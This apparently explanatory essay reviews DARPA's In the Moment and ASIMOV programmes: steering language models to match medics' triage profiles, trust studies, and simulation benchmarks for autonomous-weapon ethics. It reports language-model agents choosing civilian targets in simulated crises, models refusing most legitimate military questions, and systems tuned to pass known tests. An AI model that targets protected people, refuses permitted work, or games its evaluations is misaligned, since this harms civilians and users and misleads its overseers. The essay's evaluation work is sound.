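The programme began with medical triage, deciding whom to treat first when there are too few medics or supplies for everyone. Triage fits DARPA's definition of a "difficult domain", in which trusted people disagree, no right answer exists, and time, information and resources are short. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) quotes DARPA as wanting algorithms that go beyond advice and "can assume human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities", meaning that they would decide without human involvement. Matt Turek of DARPA also told Army Technology that he expected some versions to let a person veto the algorithm.

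DARPA planned two years of work on small-unit triage, followed by 18 months on mass-casualty events (DARPA, 2022). Some of its contractors measure how people decide, Parallax Advanced Research and the software company Kitware build the algorithms, and CACI International evaluates them (DARPA, 2023).

### From a medic's choices to a profile

The researchers first describe a person by decision-maker attributes, which are measurable traits in how that person makes hard choices. One is "volume of life", the weight a medic gives to saving as many people as possible. A medic who scores high on it might treat three moderately injured soldiers and leave one who is close to death, while a medic who scores low would start with the dying soldier.

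To measure an attribute, researchers give people psychological questionnaires and short dilemmas, called probes, each of which forces a choice that the attribute should influence. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues estimated in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (2025) that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. Few medics have time for that many, so the team used fewer and filled the gaps with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump over each observed answer and adds the bumps into a smooth curve.

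The curve also records how consistent a person is. A medic who always picks the middle course can have the same average as one who swings between extremes. In the team's small internal test, curves also spread out the alignment scores. With single-number targets, most scores fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of a possible 1.0, even when the designers had written the machine's decisions to match perfectly.

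### Steering a model towards the profile

The simplest way to steer a language model is to describe the desired attribute in its instructions. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, did this and added a weighted vote. To get a "high fairness" decision, they asked the model the same question ten times, five with instructions to be very fair and five with instructions to be unfair. Each answer given under the fair instructions added a point to the option it chose, and each answer given under the unfair instructions subtracted one. If the fair answers favoured treating casualty A four to one and the unfair answers favoured casualty B four to one, then A scored 4 − 1 = 3 and B scored 1 − 4 = −3.

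Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later design in which the language model no longer makes the choice. It rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, with a few worked examples to guide it, and ordinary arithmetic then picks the option closest to the target profile. A person can inspect the ratings, and the same ratings serve for any profile. (The programme also tested software that looks up earlier triage decisions by people with a similar profile and adapts them.)

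In one case in *ALIGN* (2025), a model must decide whom to treat first after a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt. The unsteered model treated the thief first because his injuries were worse. After instructions to value "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients who have behaved well, it treated the other person first.

This example applies Kitware's method to the case, using invented numbers. Suppose the model rates the two options on moral desert and on protocol focus, the tendency to stick to the triage rules, and those rules put the worse injury first. Medic A cares mostly about protocol, and medic B mostly about desert.

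| | Moral desert | Protocol focus | Distance from medic A (0.2, 0.8) | Distance from medic B (0.8, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the thief first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Treat the other person first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

Distance here means straight-line distance, so between medic A and the thief it is √[(0.2 − 0.1)² + (0.8 − 0.9)²] = 0.14. A machine matched to medic A treats the thief, and one matched to medic B treats the other person. A third medic with a profile of (0.5, 0.6) would be exactly 0.5 from both options. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the paper behind Kitware's method, leaves out such ties when it calculates accuracy, but a machine in the field would have to break them.

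### Scoring the match

A multiple-choice test can be scored by accuracy. Hu's team gave each answer 1 if it showed the requested level of an attribute and 0 if not, averaged the scores within each attribute, and then averaged those results across attributes.

For comparing a machine with a particular person, Cohn's team used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If P describes the person's choices, Q describes the machine's, and M is the average of the two, then

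JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(i) log₂[P(i) / M(i)].

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose that in 8 of 10 cases a medic takes the option that saves more lives. A machine that does so in 5 of 10 has a divergence of 0.07 from the medic, and one that does so in 2 of 10 has a divergence of 0.28.

Measures like this compare overall patterns of choices and ignore which case produced which choice, so they can miss disagreements about individual cases. If the medic takes the life-saving option in five of ten cases and the machine takes it in the other five, the divergence is 0, although they disagree about every patient.

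### How well language models take on a profile

Hu's team wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. They tested four small open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, ten times each. The table gives their combined score, a type of average that is high only if the model follows both "high" and "low" instructions.

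| Model | No steering | Instructions only | Instructions and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 41.3 | 42.1 | 42.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.1 | 63.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.8 | 74.7 | 84.3 |

Steering worked well for three of the models and failed for Falcon, possibly because of how that model handles its instructions. Utilitarianism and risk aversion were harder to instil than protocol focus and continuing care. However, protocol focus had only three scenarios, so each accounted for almost 6 per cent of overall accuracy.

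Cognitive scientists wrote the answer options so that any reader could easily see which attribute each one expressed. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognise the option its instructions describe, but not that it would decide as a particular medic would. All four models are also now several generations old.

Later work has widened the tests. *Steerable Pluralism* replaced "high" and "low" with targets anywhere between 0 and 1 and compared its method with four others on two further datasets. Papers by other researchers, including *DecisionFlow* (2025), have used Hu's triage scenarios to test their own methods. In undated slides titled *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues from the programme's evaluation team report that steered models matched their targets significantly better than unsteered ones, both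 on each of the four attributes tested and on four-attribute profiles taken from human participants. The result held for more than one language model, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

### Whether people delegate to a machine that matches them

Models are matched to human moral judgement so that people will delegate decisions to them. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the central test as whether the alignment score between a person and an algorithm contributes to that person's willingness to delegate. In Cohn's experiments, participants saw the decisions of anonymous decision-makers without being told which were machines. They rated how much they trusted each one and said whether they would let it decide similar cases.

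In the first full trial, participants' alignment with a machine did not significantly predict their trust in it. The 32 participants were military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics. Cohn and his co-authors attributed the result to their measurements, since they had used only about 12 probes per attribute and participants had often found the scenarios unclear. For the next study, they shortened the scenarios and added a standard injury-severity score for each patient. Alignment then predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but not reliably for quality of life, the weight a medic gives to how well survivors will function.

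The team then changed how it calculated the profiles, using answers from a larger group of people as a reference, and reanalysed the same data. This time alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. That is encouraging, but researchers who revise a measure after a disappointing result can easily fit it to chance patterns, so the quality-of-life finding needs to be tested on a new sample.

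Smith's team tested 263 civilians with no medical training. Participants had 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating when the AI's triage decision matched their own (p = .02). Those who saw no explanations tended to trust the AI less, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = .10).

The strongest results come from McVay and colleagues, who analysed data from 64 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics. Each saw decisions by a machine matched to them, an unsteered machine and a deliberately mismatched one. When choosing between the matched and unsteered machines, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time. This equals Kitware's stated target for the programme's second phase; the target for the first phase was 60 per cent.

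The same slides report a correlation of about .22 between alignment and trust, so alignment accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings. The two figures are compatible, because a small but steady preference can settle most either-or choices. But a forced choice between two machines does not show that a medic who could keep the decision would hand it to either of them. Two of Kitware's developers are also among the evaluators' co-authors, so an outside replication would be valuable.

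### When the trusted person is wrong

A machine that copies a medic also copies the medic's mistakes. The researchers respond that their cases have no right answer, so agreement with a trusted person is the best standard available. This argument holds only if somebody has correctly identified which cases have no right answer.

Two of the attributes in McVay's study show how easily reasonable differences in judgement can mix with breaches of the law. "Merit focus" is the tendency to rank patients by their moral responsibility for what happened, and "affiliation focus" is the tendency to favour one's own unit. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat wounded soldiers, whichever side they are on. If two soldiers have equally urgent wounds, medics have to choose on some other ground and may reasonably differ. But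 if the enemy soldier's wound is more urgent, the medic must treat that soldier first, and a machine matched to a medic with a strong affiliation focus would wrongly put its own side's soldier first.

Trust does not protect against this. The civilians in Smith's study had no training to judge whether they or the AI had made the better decision, but they trusted the AI more when it agreed with them.

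Cohn and colleagues accept much of this. They write that matched systems should "complement rather than override doctrinal baselines". Fixed rules would then determine which options are allowed, and the profile would be used only to choose among them. In the thief's case, under a rule to treat the worse injury first, medic B's preference would count only if the injuries were equally bad. This seems right, though it gives the profile a much smaller role. The experiments measured trust and delegation, and the results do not show how often the matched machines followed medical doctrine.

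### Who chooses the person to match

Somebody also has to decide whose judgement to trust, which is itself a moral decision. For example, Cohn and his co-authors write that a machine matched to a medic who puts great weight on quality of life might give patients with severe disabilities lower priority. An army could copy that machine to every unit, spreading the bias far beyond one medic's patients.

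DARPA expects the programme to determine which human characteristics matter most. The programme has had ethical and legal advisers since the start, and Cohn's team wants developers to deal with bias and keep decisions traceable from the first stages of design. Another defence is that a written profile makes the moral choice visible. If a commander sets affiliation focus to 0.9, an inspector can find and challenge that number, whereas a human medic's loyalties are not recorded in this way.

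Neither reply determines who should choose. The wounded have an obvious interest in the answer, and one possible use McVay's team lists is software that acts as a patient's advocate. A drone strike has no equivalent, because nobody can ask the family in the farmhouse how much risk they would accept.

### From triage to the use of force

Cohn's team argues that the approach should carry over to other military decisions, such as those about rules of engagement. They reason that attributes are stable traits, so a person who avoids risk in one setting will tend to avoid it in others, and that the settings share time pressure, uncertainty and ethical trade-offs.

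There is some evidence of transfer within triage. McVay's team reports that profiles measured with the probes predicted what people did in a less restricted virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and how they reacted to a threat, but gives no effect sizes. Researchers have also begun to try the approach outside triage. The second phase of In the Moment, which began in April 2025, includes cyber defence, and the programme funded the 2025 project that produced *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*.

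None of these experiments involved a decision to attack, and there are good reasons to expect that such decisions would be harder for a machine. A commander has to choose whom to harm rather than whom to help, and enemies disguise themselves to mislead, which patients rarely do. The triage tests also gave the machine a short list of options and a description of the injuries, whereas a drone would have to work out its options and the situation from its sensors.

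The programme's history suggests that the relevant attributes depend on the setting. Cohn's team started with willingness to deny care, quality of life and mission success. It then tried maximisation, orthodoxy and sacred values before settling on volume of life and quality of life. McVay's team used four others. If researchers had to keep revising the list for triage alone, they will probably need a new one for targeting. They would then have to collect new probes from commanders and test again whether the profile predicts what those commanders do.

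### Whether language models refuse unlawful orders

The most basic test of whether a language model keeps to a fixed baseline is whether it refuses an order that would plainly break the law of war. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, put such requests to eight leading models. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that they used 322 prompts, on subjects such as targeting civilians or using banned weapons, and that most models refused more than 90 per cent and the best more than 98 per cent. It also warns that these refusals are fragile and may not last through long exchanges, deliberate attempts to get round them, or tasks that give the model more autonomy.

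The simulations in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* suggest that the warning is justified. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 act as agents in 90 simulated crises, choosing targets over several turns. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Training a model to refuse explicitly unlawful requests may not help in this setting, because the model makes the unlawful choice itself. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

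A more recent test, *WARBENCH* (2026), measured legal compliance across 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0 per cent. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough for the limited computers at the tactical edge, scored 31.0 per cent. Small models like this often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas with no sign of recognising that the law protects them. How readily a model refused was also a poor predictor of how lawfully it behaved when it did take part. No model refused a scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although these were as violent as the rest. This suggests that something other than the legal content triggers many refusals.

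Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found a similar gap outside military settings. Their results suggest that models refuse more easily than they judge whether refusal is right. They asked models to help get round rules that were deeply unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 per cent of these requests. In 57.5 per cent of cases, they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience but still declined to help.

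A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of unlawful orders, but it would be useless to an army. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates of up to 98.2 per cent on legitimate military questions. A fair test therefore has to include lawful requests and check the answers. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) partly does this, with 519 prompts drawn from the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations, scored for both accuracy and refusal.

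AI companies do not have to pass any such test before they sell a model. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that the leading laboratories set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests for whether a model is safe enough to sell, even to the government, do not cover international law or military decision support. An army that wants to know how a model handles an unlawful order will therefore have to test it itself, ideally in the multi-turn settings where Drinkall's models failed.

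## Testing ethical behaviour in simulation before fielding

Written tests can show whether a language model refuses an unlawful order, but not whether a drone notices a family in a farmhouse. Testers cannot use a real family to find out, but in a simulator they can send the squad's drone past the farmhouse thousands of times, changing the weather, the people or the position of the vehicle each time. They often build the scene from digital twins, which are detailed simulations of a particular system and its surroundings.

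In January 2024 DARPA invited bids for a programme that would use simulation runs to measure ethical conduct. It named the programme ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Those values include the law of war, the rules of engagement and adherence to the commander's intent.

In its 2024 call for bids, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, DARPA asked for ways to measure how ethically difficult a proposed use is and how ready a system is for that use. Searching an empty desert for a lone tank is ethically easier than searching a farming district for a personnel carrier, so a drone could be ready for the first use but not the second.

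Ethical readiness measures how well an autonomous system handles ethically difficult situations. DARPA modelled its scale for this, called autonomy readiness levels, on the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how close a technology is to practical use.

### What DARPA asked contractors to deliver

Each contractor builds a benchmark, a fixed way of testing and scoring other people's systems. None of them builds weapons or the software that controls them. DARPA chose autonomous weapons as the subject because it considers lethal ones the most ethically demanding use of autonomy.

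The programme has two 12-month phases. In the first, contractors break the Pentagon's five AI principles down into things a tester can observe, such as whether the drone stayed out of a forbidden area. They also build a simulator that can produce camera, infrared, laser and radar data, and they try the benchmark on scenarios they choose themselves. The optional second phase adds harder cases, such as orders that change or an enemy who pretends to have protected status. The government may also collect real sensor data in this phase to check the simulator against.

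For each of the five principles, DARPA wanted a definition of every readiness level, the evidence each level requires and a scoring method. It also wanted a list of "test ports", the points at which testers can read the software's intermediate results, such as its list of detected objects. Without them, a tester who sees a drone hold its fire cannot tell whether the software recognised civilians or missed the target. DARPA accepted that future weapons may therefore have to be at least partly open to inspection, which may meet objections from suppliers who guard their code.

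The agency set three measures of success.

| Measure | DARPA's example | First-phase target | Second-phase target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of cases the benchmark can score correctly | 800 of 1,000, or 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability: share of near-identical cases that get the same score | 30 of 50, or 60% | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness: how far the list of inputs can shrink with little loss of coverage | 100 inputs cut to 40, or 2.5 | None | Not yet decided |

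All three measure how well the benchmark works, not how ethically the weapon behaves. A benchmark could reach 95 per cent coverage by correctly reporting that a drone attacks civilians in every case.

Before testers can calculate a percentage for repeatability, someone has to decide which small changes to a scene matter ethically. The score should stay the same if testers swap a camera image for a laser scan of the same scene, but it should probably change if they move a child from the cellar to the yard, even though nothing else differs.

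Breaking down the principles involves similar choices. DARPA's sample table puts the ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system under "reliable", although the Pentagon's principles put it under "governable". This may be a mistake, but a drone that is hard to deactivate would score lower under a different principle depending on which document the contractor followed.

### A test from mission to verdict

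DARPA (2024) announced in December that it had awarded seven contracts. One went to Kitware, which also works on In the Moment. Kitware (2024) described its task as creating a benchmark for how well autonomous systems follow US military values. The fullest published account of an ASIMOV-style test is *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Kitware, the University of Pennsylvania, the simulation company Duality and others. It acknowledges DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but it uses ASIMOV's readiness levels and test ports.

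A tester begins by writing down the mission and the commander's intent in ordinary English. For the squad's drone, this might be "find personnel carriers in this square kilometre and mark them for attack, the ones nearest the village first, but mark nothing close to civilians". The ranking of targets is part of the intent and can change the drone's behaviour. When Diller's team changed only the ranking, their drone searched in a different order and took a different path.

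The team then breaks each principle down into things it can measure. A principle leads to an attribute, such as object detection. The attribute leads to a behaviour, such as detecting the objects that matter for the task, and the behaviour leads to an observable, such as detecting one particular vehicle. For its trial, the team derived 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables from the five principles.

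A language model then converts a scenario description, such as "one or two vehicles, 20 to 40 metres away", into a specification that the simulator can read. Other software generates variants of the specification, tens of thousands if necessary, and checks them for overlapping objects, such as a tree inside a truck.

The variants differ in features that affect how hard the case is, such as weather, GPS signal quality and the number of bystanders. The researchers rate each feature from 0 to 100 and give the whole scenario the lowest rating. In their sample table for spotting vehicles from the air, light rain rates 20, slight fog rates 30, and time of day and altitude rate higher, so the scenario rates 20. This rule prevents a drone from being certified for heavy rain on the basis of success in thick fog on a dry day.

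The difficulty rating works less well for failures. A scenario with the thickest fog and no rain would rate only 10, so a drone that failed in it would appear to have failed an easy case. The sample table also measures how hard the vehicle is to see, which is only part of ethical difficulty. A personnel carrier in bright sunshine is easy to see, but deciding what to do about it is hard if there is a family at the window behind it. Testers can write other tables that rate how many civilians there are and how close they are.

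The simulator then feeds images to the drone's actual control software, which steers the simulated drone through the scene while both programs keep logs. Testers can also replace the software's detections with a correct list of everyone present. If the drone still marks the carrier beside the family, the fault is in its decision rules, so better cameras will not fix it.

Each observable counts as a pass or a fail. The table below takes its numbers from a scoring example by Diller and colleagues, but its checks are invented.

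| Check | Difficulty | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks nothing close to civilians | 30 | Pass | Fail |
| Detects the carrier | 80 | Pass | Pass |
| Reports its position | 50 | Pass | Pass |
| **Score: lowest difficulty among the passes** | | 30 | 50 |
| **Share of checks passed** | | 100% | 67% |

The drone scores 30 in a clean first run and 50 in the second, when it marks a target beside civilians. The failure shows up only in the share of checks passed. Over both runs, the drone averages a score of 40 with 83 per cent of checks passed, so a reader who saw only the score would think it had improved on its first run. The researchers chose this method to track passes and failures separately, which is reasonable as long as nobody quotes the score alone.

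Averages can also hide a serious fault. A drone that passed 134 of the 135 observables would score 99 per cent, even if the one it failed was about attacking near civilians. A buyer has to look at the attributes one by one and decide which ones the drone must never fail.

People have to decide whether a system is ready. DARPA asked contractors to propose thresholds for the lower readiness levels at the end of the first phase and for the higher levels at the end of the second, but a threshold cannot determine how much risk is acceptable in a particular village. The senior officials who review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 would make that judgement.

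### A drone that did its task but ignored bystanders

Diller's team tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone that searched for military equipment such as a mobile radar. The drone flew to the area given in an intelligence report, searched it in parallel strips and marked a target when it had a confident detection, views from several angles and the same label in consecutive frames. The researchers ran 215 configurations, varying the drone's direction of approach, the concealment, and the number and nearness of civilians.

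The drone was good at telling civilians, enemies and objects apart, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilian bystanders, even in configurations rated low in difficulty. The researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

This result is useful because the drone would have passed an ordinary performance test. It recognised the civilians but did not use that information. This is not very surprising, since none of the three conditions for marking a target, as the researchers describe them, concerns civilians. The trial shows that the benchmark can detect a large and fairly obvious gap in one simple system. It is still unknown whether the benchmark would detect a subtle fault in a system whose designers had tried to protect bystanders. The researchers plan to test more systems and scenarios.

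They also acknowledge that breaking the principles down takes a lot of work by people with expertise in both robotics and the mission. They say their simulations cannot measure whether a hardware kill switch works or how well the machine withstands physical tampering by an enemy.

### Other ways to find the hard cases

The contractors differ mainly in how they look for difficult scenarios. Kitware starts from a list of principles and samples variations. CoVar, an AI company, has an $8 million ASIMOV contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). It wants to represent the ethics of a scenario mathematically. Its framework, GEARS (Gauging Ethical Autonomous Reliable Systems), stores scenarios and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs, which are networks of objects and the relations between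 them. For the farmhouse, one link might record that the carrier is next to the house, another that the house shelters four people, and a third that the commander has forbidden harm to residents. A program could then search for chains of links in which obeying one instruction means breaking another.

Duality AI supplies the digital twins for both CoVar and Kitware (Duality AI, 2025). Its Falcon simulator can read CoVar's graphs and build scenes from them, including twins of the terrain, vehicles and people and simulated camera, infrared, laser and radar data. In Duality AI's press release, CoVar's chief technology officer calls the project "a new mathematics of ethics". This describes an ambition, and neither company appears to have published test results for GEARS. Because CoVar and Kitware use the same simulator, errors in it may affect both benchmarks. For example, if Falcon renders people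 under trees too clearly, both benchmarks will overestimate a drone's ability to spot them.

The University of New South Wales (UNSW) leads a project called Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems, in partnership with Arizona State University. UNSW describes the team, which includes ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and engineers, but not the method. In adversarial testing generally, one program, the generator, creates scenarios to make another program fail. If the squad's drone correctly spares a farmhouse with people in the yard, the generator might move the people indoors, then park the carrier closer, then add smoke. It keeps the changes that bring the drone closer to making a mistake.

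A related framework from Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), RESPECT, is to use a language model, prompted by people and algorithms, to alter scenarios and raise the stress step by step. Saab expects the process both to test autonomous systems and to help them learn ethical behaviour. These purposes conflict to some extent, because a system trained on the test scenarios has an advantage on them that it will not have in the field.

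The same team has published a working method for choosing tests. Simulations can be expensive, and random ones mostly produce uninteresting cases. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, use the results so far to pick the next scenarios. One statistical model predicts what the system will do in a scenario, for example how much damage it will cause. A second model predicts how a person would judge that outcome. The value of testing scenario x is

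V(x) = I(g; y | D) + E[I(h; z | D) + E(h)].

Here D stands for the results so far, g for the model of outcomes y, and h for the model of judgements z. I is the information a new result would add, and E is an expected value. The first term is higher for tests that would teach the researchers more about the system's behaviour, the second for tests that would teach them more about the person's values, and the third for outcomes that match what the person has asked to see.

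In one trial, a simulated drone searched for fires and decided whether to spray retardant. The researchers could move a museum, a petrol station, a food court and houses around the map. They asked for cases in which spraying would do a lot of chemical damage and fire could spread easily between buildings. Because people tire after judging hundreds of cases, GPT-4o replaced the human judge and compared outcomes in pairs. Across trials that also covered power grids and traffic routing, the method generated up to twice as many of the requested cases as simpler methods and covered up to 1.25 times as much of the range of possible scenarios.

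None of these trials involved a weapon. The researchers measured success with a formula they had written to match their instructions to GPT-4o. The result therefore shows that the search finds what somebody has described, but not that the description captures good ethics. In their ethics statement, the researchers make no claim that any criterion is correct. MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* reports that the team still needs to study whether the scenarios help real users make decisions.

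Chuchu Fan, the senior researcher, told MIT News that rules and guardrails only prevent what people can imagine, and that her team wanted to discover "the unknown unknowns". The method partly achieves this, since it can find an unexpected and dangerous arrangement of the museum and the petrol station. But the researchers must fix the range of scenarios and the list of measured outcomes in advance, so the method cannot find dangers involving something they left out of the simulator, such as a school bus.

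| Team | Announced approach | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Kitware, with Duality | Break principles into observable checks and score them | One simulated search drone in 215 configurations |
| CoVar, with Duality | Represent scenarios and intent as graphs | None found |
| Saab and MIT | Alter scenarios with a language model and raise the stress | Test selection for power grids, a fire drone and traffic |
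| UNSW and Arizona State | Generate cases adversarially | A calculation on how to weight ethical measures |

The other three contractors are Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center and Systems & Technology Research. DARPA's announcement does not describe what each is doing. DARPA's web page for the programme, *ASIMOV*, gives its aims but no results.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the squad's drone never marks a target close to civilians in n simulated runs. Its true failure rate might still be above zero, because a rare failure may not have turned up yet. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a record this clean would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

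(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs without failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| 215 | 1.4% | 140 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.3 |

If a system completes n test runs without an ethical failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, a force that flies 10,000 missions a year could therefore still expect up to 30 failures a year. After 100,000 clean runs, it could expect at most about one every three years. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs, which is feasible only in simulation. A single failure in the n runs raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n.

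Diller and colleagues call the share of checks passed "confidence", but 5 passes out of 5 and 500 out of 500 both give 100 per cent. Their 215 configurations fell into 12 difficulty levels, an average of about 18 per level. A perfect record over 18 runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 15 per cent.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If testers make 1,000 runs by simulating 10 farmhouses under 100 slightly different lighting conditions each, they learn much more about those 10 farmhouses than about farmhouses in general. If the drone's mistakes depend mostly on the layout, the effective number of runs is closer to 10, and the upper bound is about 26 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

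Even independent runs give a failure rate only for the mix of cases that the testers chose. Suppose the drone completes 100,000 runs without failure, but a family is hidden behind the vehicle in only 100 of them. For hidden families, the upper bound is 3/100, or 3 per cent. If the squad operates in a district where one mission in five involves a hidden family, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 per cent, which is 200 times the upper bound of 0.003 per cent calculated from the full set of runs.

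Searches for hard cases make failures look more common than they are. If an adversarial generator makes a drone fail in 30 of 100 scenarios, the drone's failure rate in the field is not necessarily 30 per cent, because the generator is designed to find failures. Testers need these searches to find faults, and a separate batch of runs, drawn at random from realistic conditions, to estimate how often the faults occur.

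### The gap between simulation and reality

Drawing that batch requires somebody to know what realistic conditions are. Developers of self-driving cars have had the same problem for years, even though they can record ordinary traffic. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) found that most frameworks built on two common types of image-generating model left out the variety of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Such a generator can produce thousands of different junctions and still hardly ever show a child running into the road. A military simulator with the same flaw might include many kinds of tank but only one kind of civilian behaviour, such as walking slowly along the road.

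Real people are also less predictable than simulated ones. When the drone approaches, a father might run towards the personnel carrier because his daughter is hiding behind it. The simulator will include that only if a designer thought of it or the software controlling the simulated people can produce it.

DARPA conceded in its call for bids that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce what real sensors record. But it said ASIMOV is meant to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well their software detects objects. Separating the two, as the test with perfect detections does, helps with diagnosis but is less useful for deciding whether a weapon is ready. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a carrier will still attack the farm even if its rules are faultless, a problem that also applies to Arkin's ethical governor.

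Besides the detailed Falcon simulator, the REBAR framework includes a flat, overhead simulation in which a simplified substitute replaces the drone's real software. Its runs can help testers find promising scenarios quickly, but they should not count towards n, because they test the substitute rather than the real software.

Testers can check the simulator by repeating some of its cases on a test range with mannequins and real vehicles and comparing the results. If a drone detects 95 per cent of people in simulation but 70 per cent on the range, the simulator is too easy. Range trials cannot replace the simulator, however, because fifty flights without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent.

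### Known tests and changing systems

A supplier who knows the test can prepare for it without making the weapon safer. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test ran. A drone maker could produce a similar result without meaning to cheat. If engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes a fixed set of scenarios, it may come to identify civilians by a gait that all the simulated ones share, and then fail to recognise a real man with a limp as a civilian.

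Allowing repeated attempts also makes a test less reliable. A drone that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. If its maker can take the test three times and submit the best result, the chance of a failure-free result rises to 75 per cent.

DARPA intends to make ASIMOV's eventual tools public, which would let outsiders find mistakes in the benchmark but would also let suppliers practise on it. To prevent software from relying on memorised answers, the government could publish a scenario generator but keep the test cases secret until the day of the test. Software could still exploit a quirk of the simulator.

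A passed test also applies only to the version tested. Parashar and colleagues state that their method assumes the system stays fixed during testing. Suppose the squad's drone has 100,000 clean runs and its maker then retrains the recognition software to spot a new enemy vehicle. The retraining could make the software worse at recognising people in wheelchairs, and nobody would know without another test. If the new version then completes 1,000 clean runs, the testers have evidence that its failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. They can claim a lower rate only if they can show that the update did not affect the relevant parts of the software.

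Automated simulation makes retesting practical. A military could require every update to pass all the old scenarios and a set of new ones, perhaps overnight. This would be harder in a war in which engineers update drone software every few days, because a commander who waits for the results may lose drones to jamming that the update would have overcome.

A system that keeps learning during missions has no fixed version to test, and after a few weeks each drone in a fleet could behave differently. The simplest solution is to freeze the software in the field, collect what the drones record, and retrain and retest at base. This gives up some of the fast adaptation that makes learning systems attractive, but it keeps the test results meaningful. The enemy can still make the results out of date by changing tactics, for instance by moving its carriers into farmyards because the drones hold their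 fire there.

### Whether ethics can be scored

DARPA is cautious about what its ASIMOV programme can achieve. T. J. Klausutis, who manages the programme, said in the DARPA announcement, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." He called the aim "wildly aspirational" and expected the programme, at a minimum, to help people agree on which questions to ask. In its call for bids, DARPA also narrowed the task to doctrine, the law of war, rules of engagement and ethical standards "that can be enumerated".

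In simulation, testers can count how often a drone entered a no-strike area and check whether it obeyed an abort command, but proportionality is as hard to measure as it is to code. A benchmark limited to countable things may leave out the judgements that people worry about most, yet have a name like "readiness" that seems to include them.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) describes a way to combine measures of ethical attributes, assuming that acceptable measures already exist. People cannot set the weights in each of thousands of simulated situations, so the researchers calculate them from the data. Human judgement comes before the simulation, when people choose the measures, and after it, when a commander picks from the remaining options.

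One example compares two scenarios for an autonomous weapon. The first scores 15 on force protection, roughly the military benefit of attacking, and 4 on proportionality. The second scores 8 and 10. A higher total means the scenario suits the weapon better.

| Basis for the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Total, scenario 1 | Total, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How results vary between scenarios | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
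| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference from the other measures | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

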